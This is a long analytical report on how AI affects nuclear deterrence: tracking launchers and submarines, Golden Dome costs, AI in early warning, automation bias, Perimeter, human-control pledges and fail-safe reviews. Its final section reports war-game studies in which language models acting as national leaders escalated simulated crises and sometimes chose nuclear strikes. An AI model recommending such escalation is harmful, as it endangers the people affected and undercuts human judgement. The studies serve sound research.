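False alarms are another obstacle, which AI could reduce. Suppose 100 launchers travel among 100,000 trucks, and software correctly flags 90 per cent of the launchers but also flags 1 per cent of the ordinary trucks. The attacker then has 90 real targets and about 1,000 false ones. Firing two warheads at each would take almost 2,200, more than the United States has deployed. If better software flagged only 0.1 per cent of the ordinary trucks, the attacker would need about 380. Press's argument about patterns in noise is most persuasive on false alarms, because software can compare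 radar images, radio signals and past movements faster than people can.

### Decoys, jamming and deception

Some of the experts at RAND's workshops argued that the owner of the launchers can also use AI. Edward Geist, who co-wrote the RAND report, returned to the subject in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which Press cites on the debate over whether AI can deceive as well as it can search. Press replies that even sceptics accept that the people who operate nuclear forces will feel less sure that those forces are safe.

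Deception, such as the use of decoys, could save many launchers. The invented state described earlier has 100 launchers, and the attacker can find 90 per cent of them. If the state adds 300 dummies that sensors cannot tell from real launchers, the attacker will find 360 objects, of which 90 are real. With the 180 warheads that were enough before, the best it can do is fire one at each of 180 objects. About 45 of those will be real, and it will destroy 36 of them. Without building any more missiles, the state is left with 64 launchers, more than the 52 that would have survived before the sensors improved.

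Decoys are a much less dangerous response than new missiles because they threaten nobody. But better sensors may be able to distinguish them from real launchers, perhaps by their heat or weight. If a rival cannot tell them apart, it may count every decoy as a launcher and build more weapons in response. That confusion would also make any treaty limit harder to check.

An owner can also counter the sensors by jamming radars, keeping launchers in tunnels or moving them when no satellite is overhead. According to *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026), Russia developed a laser called Peresvet to dazzle satellites that might watch its mobile missiles, and its defence minister announced in 2019 that at least five missile divisions had one. China also has laser sites. Peresvet is some of the best evidence that a nuclear state takes the danger of tracking seriously, and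 it shows that states can respond without building more warheads.

Allison and Herzog (2025) report a similar contest over secret bomb programmes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. Software that analyses heat images of nuclear sites has shown early promise, but states disguise those sites, so finding them automatically remains difficult. Moving launchers would probably be even harder to find.

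### Submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to find, and finding them would do the most damage to deterrence. Britain normally has only one on patrol, and its survival depends almost entirely on whether an enemy knows where it is.

Lieber and Press deny that submarines are inherently safe. They point out that at times during the Cold War the United States followed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, without modern AI. This shows that determined navies can find noisy submarines, but it is little evidence that they can find quiet ones. Press expects underwater drones to make the search easier. He also mentions quantum sensors, which would use the behaviour of matter at very small scales to make more precise measurements. In 2023 he said that even sceptics expected fairly mature versions of these sensors in about a decade.

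Seawater limits submarine detection in ways that software cannot overcome. It blocks radar and most light, so navies search mainly by sound. Sound bends as temperature and pressure change with depth, and ships, storms and marine animals add noise. AI may pick out a faint engine hum from that noise, but it cannot recover a sound that never reached the microphone. A small battery-powered drone cannot keep up with a nuclear-powered submarine for long, and it has trouble reporting what it hears without surfacing.

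Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *Correspondence*, argue that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid basis for thinking that American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable, and that this casts doubt on the whole idea of a new era. The objection is fair for American submarines, but a country with fewer or louder ones may be at greater risk. Opinion has changed little since. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with the former American officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, lists AI that makes the oceans transparent among future capabilities. No public evidence shows that any navy can now use AI to track a rival's whole submarine fleet.

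### Should states cut their arsenals when sensors improve?

Lieber and Press conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid further nuclear cuts. They argue that when treaties remove launchers, sensors and conventional weapons, which keep improving, have fewer targets to find and destroy. Within its limits, the formula supports their argument. If the invented state cut its force from 100 launchers to 50 while the attacker could find 90 per cent of them, only about seven would survive.

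But a treaty can limit the attacker too. If it capped the attacker at 100 warheads and the state kept all 100 launchers, about 26 launchers would survive instead of 14. Arms control fails in Lieber and Press's example because it reduces the number of targets but not the number of weapons aimed at them.

They also think that restraint would gain little, because Washington will keep improving its sensors and precision weapons for conventional wars in any case. In their view, this makes arms racing "nearly inevitable". The argument is convincing for sensors, which armies need for many purposes, but less so for the weapons that would carry out a disarming strike. Sensors cannot destroy launchers on their own, and Washington can still choose how many accurate warheads to deploy and how close to put them.

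### Interceptors and the missiles that survive

With missile defence, the attacker can also try to shoot down whatever its first strike misses. A shield that can stop ten missiles would still let 42 through if 52 survived the strike, but only about four if 14 survived. Sensors that find launchers and interceptors that stop missiles are therefore more threatening together than either is alone. To get 52 missiles through again, the country under attack would need about 456 launchers, compared with 382 if the attacker had better sensors but no missile defence.

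The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of government programmes, studied a missile shield like Golden Dome and put its cost at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The largest part would be 7,800 satellites armed with interceptors, able to engage ten intercontinental missiles launched at nearly the same time. *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, published by The War Zone, reports that the satellites would cost $743 billion.

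The number is so large because satellites close to the Earth cannot stay over one place. An interceptor must reach a missile during the three to five minutes that the missile's engines burn, and at any moment nearly all the satellites are too far away. Having 20 within reach, enough to send two at each of ten missiles, therefore takes 7,800 in orbit. Air resistance also brings each satellite down after about five years, so the United States would have to launch roughly 30,000 to keep 7,800 in orbit for two decades.

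Stein and colleagues explain how much depends on speed. An interceptor's reach is roughly

r = v × (b − t)

where v is its speed, b is how long the missile's engines burn, and t is the delay before the interceptor sets off. Against a fast missile that burns for 100 seconds, an interceptor travelling at 4 kilometres a second can reach 220 kilometres if the delay is 45 seconds. Cutting the delay to 15 seconds extends this to 340 kilometres. Each satellite then covers about 2.4 times the area, so the fleet can be less than half the size.

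This gives a strong financial reason to automate the decision to fire. Stein and colleagues warn that a 15-second delay would leave almost no time for a person to decide, and that the system might shoot at a peaceful space launch. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, has named AI as one of the technologies he hopes will lower its costs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

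### What Golden Dome is meant to do

Trump's order of January 2025 called for protection against all missile attacks, including those from Russia and China. PBS News (2026) reports that he at first priced the system at $175 billion and expected it to be fully operational before his term ends in January 2029. The plan has since become more modest. In September 2026 Guetlein announced that the first stage would connect existing defences by 2028 to counter an attack by a "rogue nation" or a "decapitation" strike, a surprise attack meant to kill or cut off a country's leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would add technologies that are not yet ready, such as lasers and new sensors.

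A shield that protected only leaders and command posts might improve stability, because it would help the United States retaliate, much as interceptors around missile fields do. But Russia and China cannot be sure the programme will stay that limited, since the original order has a much wider aim.

The Pentagon estimates the cost at $185 billion over ten years, and Guetlein argues that outsiders have misunderstood the design. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the Pentagon has refused to brief CBO on the design. The two figures cover different periods and probably different systems, so the gap reflects more than a disagreement about prices. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington research group, estimates between $250 billion and $2.4 trillion, depending mostly on how many interceptors go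 into space.

The space-based interceptors are at an early stage. Guetlein reported in August that 12 contractors had passed ground tests, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. But Interfax-Ukraine's *Пентагон виключив SpaceX*, citing Bloomberg's sources, reports that by December the Pentagon had dropped SpaceX and several other firms from parts of the competition because they had failed the first stage. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* calls funding the biggest risk to the timetable. Trump asked Congress for about $18 billion more for 2027 through a special budget bill that now looks unlikely to pass.

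### How Russia and China can reply

CBO judged that Russia or China could already overwhelm the missile defense system it studied, but that they might still enlarge their arsenals to be sure of it. Each has to plan for the possibility that an American first strike would leave it only a few missiles, which even a limited defense could stop.

Adding missiles would be an attractive response because it costs much less than adding interceptors. CBO's design needs 780 satellites for every missile it can engage. If the fleet grew in proportion, each extra missile launched from the same area at the same time would require about $17 billion worth of satellites, far more than any missile costs. Stein and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Chinese silos, which they find would take several thousand interceptors to counter even on their most optimistic assumptions, and tens of thousands on harsher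 ones.

In the 1980s, Soviet experts planned to counter Reagan's missile shield with more and better missiles, along with weapons to attack the shield itself. Today, Russia or China could respond to a shield with extra warheads, cheap unarmed missiles that draw fire, and faster-burning engines. They could also attack its satellites from the ground. An American laboratory estimated in 1990 that such an attack would cost about a fortieth as much as the undefended interceptors it destroyed, though Stein and colleagues think current Russian and Chinese weapons are much more expensive than those in the study.

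A missile can also go around the defences. Putin has suggested that the Sarmat could fly over the South Pole, away from most American radars, and Stein and colleagues discuss whether it could carry a weapon that travels partway round the Earth in orbit before coming down. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026) calculates that ground radars might detect such a weapon less than 10 minutes before it struck, compared with about 20 minutes for an ordinary missile. The United States would still have time to launch in the cases the paper examines, so an attacker could not count on escaping retaliation. But to launch in time, American leaders might have to act on satellite warnings before radar had confirmed them.

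China appears to be developing interceptors as well as ways to evade them. In October 2026 one of its satellites fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth, according to three unnamed people quoted in The Korea Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026). Nobody has said publicly whether it hit. China's defence ministry did not comment, and Trump replied that the United States also tests weapons in space. One attempt is far from a working shield, which would need thousands of satellites in either country's case. But if both countries built one, each would have to account for the other's interceptors when deciding how many missiles it needed.

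### Why China is building

For decades China kept a small force that an American first strike might have destroyed, and held that it did not need to be certain it could retaliate. Press thinks China changed its mind as it became more powerful and more active abroad. Vipin Narang, a former Pentagon official, has argued that China dug its silo fields specifically to disrupt American nuclear planning. China says it keeps only the minimum force its security requires.

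Chinese specialists worried about whether the country's missiles would survive long before the silos appeared. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), Li Bin, a nuclear expert at Tsinghua University in Beijing, studied the DF-31, then China's main mobile long-range missile, and a proposed American radar satellite system. He doubted that the satellites could follow the missiles continuously, but concluded that the missiles' survival was still not guaranteed because the American arsenal was so large. On that reasoning, China had grounds to build more missiles even if nobody could track the ones it had.

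Missile defence is the other reason that Chinese specialists have given. Stein and colleagues report that senior Chinese diplomats and military experts spoke of copying the Soviet plan to counter Reagan's missile shield. They called this the "Andropov solution", after the Soviet leader of the time. Earlier American defences could have prompted the silo fields, but not Golden Dome, which Trump ordered four years after outside analysts discovered the fields in 2021.

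Silos are useful even against an attacker with better sensors. Satellites can photograph them, but destroying them takes many warheads. The three northern fields have about 320 silos. Targeting each with two warheads would take 640, more than a third of the warheads the United States has deployed. If each silo had a 96 per cent chance of being destroyed, about 13 would survive. The attacker would also have to target the empty silos unless it knew which ones were empty.

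A government might well build such a force because it feared AI would soon find its mobile launchers, but it might also do so only because it worried about the number of American warheads or wanted more leverage in a confrontation with Washington. Li's article shows that the concern about numbers predates the present AI race, and no Chinese official is publicly known to have named AI as a reason for the silos. Better sensors and Golden Dome may have more influence on how many of those silos China fills, which it can still decide.

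## AI in early warning and nuclear command

Missile silos are vulnerable because satellites can photograph them, so a country may have to launch its silo-based missiles before an attack arrives. This has made early warning important to the United States and Russia for decades, and China's new silos make it more important to China too. AI could expose false alarms sooner and give leaders more time to think. But officers who come to trust such a system may also believe it when it is wrong.

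### Where the half hour goes

No government publishes a timetable for responding to a nuclear attack, so the minutes in this table are illustrative. In the first case, the missile comes from another continent, and the government waits for ground radar to confirm what its satellites detected. Radar would pick up such a missile about ten minutes after launch. In the second case, the missile comes from a submarine, and the government acts on satellite data alone.

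| Step | Long-range missile, with radar check | Submarine missile, without radar check |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: satellites see the heat of the launch | 2 | 2 |
| Assessment: officers judge whether the attack is real | 10 | 2 |
| Conference: officers brief the leader and advisers | 3 | 3 |
| Decision: the leader chooses a response | 10 | 3 |
| Order: staff send it, crews check it and fire | 5 | 5 |
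| Total flight time | 30 | 15 |

The leader gets whatever time the other steps leave over. If F is the missile's flight time, the time for a decision is

D = F − (detection + assessment + conference + order)

If AI cut a minute from the assessment and another from the conference, the leader facing a submarine missile would have five minutes instead of three. The gain against the long-range missile would be proportionally smaller, from 10 minutes to 12, because most of the assessment is spent waiting for the missile to come within radar range, and software cannot shorten that wait. A government could skip the radar check and give its leader 18 minutes, but the leader would have only one source of evidence.

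A few extra minutes would not allow a thorough debate. AI Frontiers points out that leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. It adds that many of the most dangerous American proposals in the Cuban Missile Crisis came in its early days, but Kennedy's advisers had time to drop them.

### What AI does at each step

Outsiders know most about the United States' use of AI in early warning and nuclear command, much less about China's and very little about Russia's. In *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, Saalman (2026) compared official documents with technical, press and industry reports on the three countries and found by far the most official information on American systems.

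At the detection stage, software can help distinguish the heat of a missile from a fire or reflected sunlight. The head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to its mission because it helped interpret large streams of data. Kimball quoted the remark in his July speech, published by the Arms Control Association. The remark is good evidence that the command uses AI, but leaves unclear whether those streams include missile warnings. Saalman, relying mostly on unofficial sources, links AI to Chinese radars and early-warning platforms. Russia has disclosed no comparable detail.

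AI could help with assessment by comparing satellite and radar data with records of earlier false alarms and with intelligence about the other side's forces. McGuire, the former American official, thinks AI will bring large benefits here. A Chinese academic at Dalian Maritime University made a similar case in 2022, arguing that more reliable warning would reduce misjudgement. Both are describing what AI could do, but American officers plausibly already use it for some of this work. There is less evidence that Chinese or Russian officers do.

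During the conference, software could summarise the attack and list possible responses. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He added that it needed more data scientists and suitable computer systems for classified work, which suggests that much of this was probably not yet in place. A language model could also draft the options, which is one reason researchers have tested such models in simulated crises. Little is publicly known about Chinese or Russian plans to use AI at this step.

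As far as outsiders can tell, a person makes the decision to use nuclear weapons in all three countries. The American president alone can authorise a nuclear strike. In China that power rests with the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party. Both governments have promised to keep the decision under human control, and Russia has made a similar promise in looser terms.

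AI probably has only a supporting role in sending launch orders. Saalman writes that AI may help with diagnosis and checks of American communications terminals, among other equipment. According to a study she cites, a Chinese launch order is expected to go from the Central Military Commission to the missile units, bypassing regional commanders, but the study gives no sign that AI would issue it. Russia inherited Perimeter, the best-known attempt to automate this step, which relied on fixed rules rather than modern AI.

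### How far to trust an alarm

An alarm means little until an officer knows how likely an attack was beforehand. Bayes' rule combines that likelihood with the quality of the warning system:

P(attack, given an alarm) = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the chance, judged before the alarm, that an attack is under way, d is the share of real attacks that the system detects, and f is how often it raises an alarm when there is no attack.

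As a hypothetical example, a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one in every 1,000 days without an attack. During a tense period, the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 10,000. Over a million days at that level of risk, there would be about 100 attacks, and the system would detect about 99 of them. It would also give about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9 per cent of its roughly 1,100 alarms would be real.

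If AI reduced false alarms to one per 100,000 quiet days, the million days would bring only ten, and 99 of the 109 alarms, or about 91 per cent, would be real. Officers would have much better reason to believe each alarm, so they might find the remaining false ones harder to dismiss.

Fear of war can raise trust in an alarm as much as a better system can. If the chance of an attack rose to 1 in 100, an alarm from the original system would also be real about 91 per cent of the time. An officer who believed the chance was that high, perhaps wrongly, would trust the alarm just as much. In calm times, if the chance of an attack were one in a million, even an alarm from the improved system would be real only about 9 per cent of the time.

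A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. Suppose radar is as reliable as the satellite system. If both gave an alarm, the chance of a real attack would rise from 9 per cent to about 99 per cent. If the radar should have detected the missiles by then but showed nothing, the chance would fall to about 0.1 per cent.

This safeguard weakens if one AI program interprets both the radar and the satellite data, because a single error could then look like two sensors agreeing. The program could also learn that radar and satellites usually agree, and discount one of them when they conflict. Separate programs with separate training data would reduce this risk, but they would cost more and might still rest on the same mistaken assumption about what an attack looks like.

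Nobody knows the true values of p, d and f. No country has detected a real nuclear missile attack, so engineers must estimate d from tests and simulations. An AI system might put the probability of an attack at 91 per cent, but that figure would depend on an assumption about how likely war was beforehand.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed a large Soviet missile attack because test data had entered the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, found no sign of missiles and ended the alert within minutes. On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip made the screens show changing numbers of incoming missiles. Some bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the sensors had detected nothing.

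The third alarm came on 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on high clouds for a few American missiles. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, recall that Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning to be a computer error and did not report it as an attack. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with so few missiles, and ground radar showed none.

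Petrov was in effect applying Bayes' rule. An attack of that size seemed very unlikely before the alarm, and a second sensor did not confirm it. The American officers in 1979 and 1980 also relied on independent sensors.

AI might have prevented the Soviet alarm if its developers had trained it on enough pictures of sunlight on clouds. But the satellite network was fairly new, and training data can lack unusual events like that reflection. The two American errors arose after the sensors had collected their data, so better image recognition would not have prevented them. A program that compared the screens with the original sensor readings could have found the mismatch quickly.

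These three cases show that warning systems fail in very different ways, but they are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. They also cannot show how often people would miss such an error, because someone has always caught it.

### Do people believe the machine?

Most evidence on automation bias comes from tasks much simpler than nuclear warning. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile from features such as wing shape. They had five practice rounds and then ten test rounds. Parts of the aircraft were hidden, and participants had seven or ten seconds for each picture.

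After each answer, participants usually received advice and could change their minds. The advice came from either an AI system or a human analyst, described as either thoroughly tested or still in training. Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether the advice was correct, and gave none in about one round in nine, for comparison.

Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time when they received advice. The estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. Some of the advice was right, so these percentages measure how much people relied on the AI, not how often it misled them.

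Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They counted only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for the survey group. When the researchers counted only rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

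Both groups also failed to follow correct advice in about 45 per cent of the trials counted. Ignoring good advice was a much more common error than accepting bad advice, and the cadets were no better at avoiding it. Some participants may have been confident in their first answer. This error also matters in a warning centre, because an officer might ignore a program that correctly identifies a false alarm.

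Military crews have trusted automated systems both too little and too much. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. In 2003 faulty automated identification in the Patriot air-defence system contributed to two accidents that killed three people.

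The cadets' results are encouraging, but they do not prove that military training prevents automation bias. Members of the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become much more familiar. The cadets also did better in the practice rounds. None of the participants had to decide whether a nuclear attack was under way, with senior commanders waiting for an answer.

An earlier research review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. This is relevant to the Bayes example because officers may be especially likely to stop questioning a warning system that rarely gives a false alarm.

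### The case for putting AI in the warning system

Even if officers trust an AI warning system more, it could still be safer because it raises fewer false alarms. In the invented example, AI cuts false alarms over a million days from 1,000 to ten. If officers believed one in 20 of the old system's false alarms, they would have believed 50. The AI system would therefore be safer even if they believed all ten of its false alarms.

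Suppose AI cut the number of false alarms from 1,000 to 10, but officers who used to believe one in 1,000 came to believe half. They would then believe five false alarms instead of one. Because false alarms would be 100 times rarer, the danger would grow only if officers became more than 100 times as likely to believe each one. Such a large increase is possible because the officers on duty during the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 were very sceptical.

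McGuire said on ChinaTalk that the slogan "no AI in NC3" is profoundly wrong. He wants AI throughout the warning and communications systems, with the president alone deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. Better detection could give a leader more time and stop some false alarms before they reached the conference. Schwartz and Horowitz add that AI could search a country's own command system for weaknesses. They expect AI to help less against a rival with few missiles, because a small attack produces less data to sort.

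Some Chinese specialists also see benefits. According to Saalman, a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing argued that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information about a rival they distrusted. It also warned that better tracking of mobile launchers would increase the pressure to strike first. Systems that help a government detect an attack can also help plan one, so their effect on stability depends partly on what else their sensors can do.

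The time AI saves may not go to leaders. Commanders could use it to prepare more options, or wait longer before telling the leader. If both sides sped up their operations, events might move too quickly for either leader to follow without AI. A government that wants more time for decisions has to reserve the saved minutes for that purpose, for example by requiring a second check before officers call the leader.

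### Perimeter and the power to retaliate

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to ensure that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Once someone activated the system, it used sensors that measured radiation, ground tremors and air pressure to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and could not communicate with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

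This design was less prone to some errors than launch on warning. Perimeter responded to explosions rather than approaching missiles, so sunlight on clouds could not have started the process. It may also have calmed Soviet leaders, since a leader who knows that retaliation will follow has less reason to rush. The danger was that a real explosion might coincide with a communications failure, leaving an isolated officer to assume that the government had been destroyed.

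Schwartz and Horowitz think Perimeter may still operate in some form. A modern version could use machine learning to recognise an attack, but its behaviour would be harder to predict than that of a system with fixed rules. Some scholars have nevertheless proposed an American version to guarantee retaliation for an attack with weapons that leave little time for a decision.

### Would an automated threat work?

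Perimeter was meant to deter an attack, but a government could also automate a nuclear threat to get its way in a crisis. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if the other side can retaliate, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Handing the decision to a computer makes the threat more believable because the leader can't back down as easily. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and one throws the steering wheel out of the window.

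They tested the idea on one sample of British members of parliament and two samples of the public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia threatened a nuclear attack if NATO came to Estonia's aid. In one version, people decided whether to carry out the threat, while in the other an automated system would respond when it detected NATO's intervention.

All three samples gave some evidence that automation made the threat more believable or more effective, though Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent". Summarising the study in War on the Rocks, an American defence magazine, they write that automated threats made participants more willing to back down. Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, gives figures from that article. More than 100 MPs and more than 1,000 citizens took part. Most participants did not change their position, but when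 the threat was automated, citizens were over 13 per cent more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and MPs were about 9 per cent more likely to support abandoning Estonia's defence.

The experiment makes it plausible that automation could give a government some leverage. It is weaker evidence about a real crisis, in which NATO would have to decide whether the system existed and whether Russia could switch it off. Russia could bluff, as Schwartz and Horowitz recognise, but NATO might call the bluff. The participants judged the threat as its targets, so their answers cannot show whether a leader would accept the risk of making it. AI Frontiers' argument that rulers want to keep this power for themselves still applies, especially to dictators.

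Schwartz and Horowitz strongly oppose building such systems. They suggest that states protect their second-strike forces, which would make automation less tempting, and agree to a binding ban on automated launch. They also want NATO to practise its response to an automated threat. But a government that wanted to bluff about having an automated launch system would have a reason to refuse inspections under the ban, even if it had no such system.

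### What governments have promised

Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's AI centre, describes a growing international consensus that AI must not replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch (Shanahan, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, 2025). The promises differ, and Xiaodon Liang's factsheet for the Arms Control Association, *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (last reviewed in July 2026), collects the main ones.

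| State | Promise | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions (May 2026) | The information behind a decision, as well as carrying it out |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (with the United States, November 2024) | The decision only |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" in nuclear weapons (2026) | Nuclear weapons in general, without naming particular steps |
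| Britain and France | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use (August 2022) | The information behind a decision, as well as carrying it out |
| India | Nuclear decisions will remain under human control (February 2026) | The decision only |
| Pakistan | Support for meaningful human control over decisions on nuclear use | The decision; it has also endorsed a broader international text |

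The factsheet lists no pledge from Israel or North Korea. Schwartz and Horowitz wrote in January 2026 that Russia had made no such pledge. Russia's later report to the conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty goes partway towards one by referring to a "decisive role" for people, but that phrase is less definite than the American or British wording.

McGuire recalls suggesting the American promise at the White House in mid-2021. Pentagon officials wondered why anyone would let AI make such a decision. They had more pressing worries, and the promise went into the 2022 nuclear review with little resistance. The United States then spent about two years seeking a similar statement from China. Pranay Vaddi, who also worked on the issue, describes the result as the same sentence appearing in both governments' accounts of the Biden-Xi meeting, not as an agreement.

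China has since become less specific. In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, it promises human control over "all relevant weapons systems" without singling out nuclear ones. Saalman thinks this leaves China's position open to change. However, the 2024 statement still stands, and the white paper's broader wording could in principle cover nuclear weapons too.

Congress put a version of the American promise into law in the defence act for 2025. Section 1638 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. In 2023, members of both houses had introduced a bill to ban federal spending on using autonomous systems to launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control.

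Governments have been more willing to make their own promises than to accept one written at the UN. None of the nine nuclear-armed states supported the General Assembly's demand for human control in December 2025. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observed in 2026 that governments had found it fairly easy to disavow letting an algorithm launch nuclear weapons, but had not formally committed to renouncing it.

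### What the promises leave out

In American policy on conventional weapons, a 2012 Pentagon directive used "in the loop" for weapons that need a person to select and authorise each target. A person "on the loop" can stop an automated attack, but the weapon can begin it without that person's approval. Nuclear states have not agreed on definitions of these terms for their command systems, and as of July 2026 the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks between the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle of human control into practice.

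The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" for conventional force, a looser standard than the human control it promises for nuclear use. Horowitz, who helped write the conventional policy as a Pentagon official, argues that the word "loop" wrongly implies that people supervise a weapon all the way to its target. Saalman thinks the two standards could complicate rules for weapons that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Crews might have to change procedures when they change warheads, and an opponent could not tell which standard applied.

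None of the promises sets a minimum time for a decision, requires separate sensors or limits the information AI may provide to a leader. Even the American wording, which covers informing a decision as well as executing it, could allow an officer to approve an AI assessment after a few seconds. The Rome assembly's proposed treaty would go further, but its ban on "reckless" uses of AI is similarly open to interpretation.

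### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American group that works to reduce nuclear danger, proposes a remedy that does not depend on a treaty. In NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams calls on every nuclear-armed state to hold regular, independent fail-safe reviews of its nuclear forces and the systems that support them. The reviews look for ways weapons might go off by accident, by mistake or without authorization.

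Williams argues that AI undermines some of the assumptions behind earlier reviews. Engineers may not be able to test a program thoroughly, and it may not behave as they designed it to. A review would need both the people who build the most advanced models and nuclear officers, because the builders generally don't understand nuclear operations and many of the officers don't understand the models. It would also have to examine intelligence and cyber systems as well as the links that carry launch orders.

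Reviewers could base tests on the false alarms of the Cold War. In 1979, test data entered the warning system by accident. Reviewers could repeat this on a copy of the system and see whether officers noticed. They could check whether one software fault would affect both the satellite and radar assessments. They could also measure how often officers rejected a confident but wrong AI assessment, and how many minutes remained when the leader received the first call.

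A government can begin such a review without trusting its rivals or showing them secret code, so a review is easier to achieve than a verified ban. But this secrecy also limits how much the review can improve stability, because rivals cannot tell whether the reviewers were independent or whether anyone fixed the faults they found. Governments could publish the questions and standards without revealing the answers. Perry World House argues that armed forces adopt new technology slowly enough for rules made now to stay useful for years. This slow adoption would also give reviewers time to find problems before officers came to depend on the software.

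## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers use war games to study what a language model might recommend in a nuclear crisis. They describe an imaginary crisis to a model, tell it to act as a country's leader, and record the moves it picks. The results have produced alarming headlines, above all that AI models launched nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of games.

### How the games work

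The scenario might be a dispute over territory or minerals. Each model receives a briefing on its country's forces, the character of its country's leader, and the rival country. Each turn, the model picks a move from a menu and a program works out the consequences.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London uses a menu of 30 moves, each with a score. He adapted it from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn, who pictured a crisis as a ladder of moves from diplomatic protest to nuclear war.

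| Score | Moves | Category |
|---|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | From complete surrender to a symbolic gesture of restraint | Concession |
| 0 | All forces return to where they were before the crisis | Return to the start |
| 3 to 100 | From a formal protest to all-out conventional war | Non-nuclear pressure |
| 125 to 350 | Putting nuclear weapons "under consideration", a test explosion, a threat against enemy forces | Nuclear signalling |
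| 450 to 725 | One or more nuclear strikes on military targets | Tactical use |
| 850 and 950 | Threatening cities, or preparing a full strike as a last warning | Strategic threat |
| 1,000 | A nuclear attack on the capital and other cities | All-out war |

The scores do not measure harm. The gap between a nuclear threat (350) and a nuclear strike (450) is the same as the gap between a test explosion (250) and a threat, although no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

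### Experiments before Payne's

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of imaginary nations and used another model to describe the consequences of each move. The available moves included trade agreements, messages, cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. According to a Substack critique by skyresearch, *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, the experiment used five models and three scenarios, with eight nations in each game.

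*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that every model initially escalated by a statistically significant amount. Peaceful moves were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally made a violent or nuclear move. These rare moves are easy to miss in testing. If a model had a 1 per cent chance of recommending a nuclear strike each time it was run, a tester who ran it 20 times would have an 82 per cent chance of never seeing that recommendation.

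In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national-security experts (214 of them, according to skyresearch) in a two-move game about a conflict between the United States and China. People and models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. They differed systematically on the rest, in ways that depended on the model. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers had a model write out a discussion among the players or asked it directly what a team would do. The simulated discussions contained little real exchange between players, and the models could not reproduce the effect of a player's background.

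This study's results depended heavily on the model and the method, so Payne oversimplifies in describing it as finding models "significantly more aggressive" than the experts.

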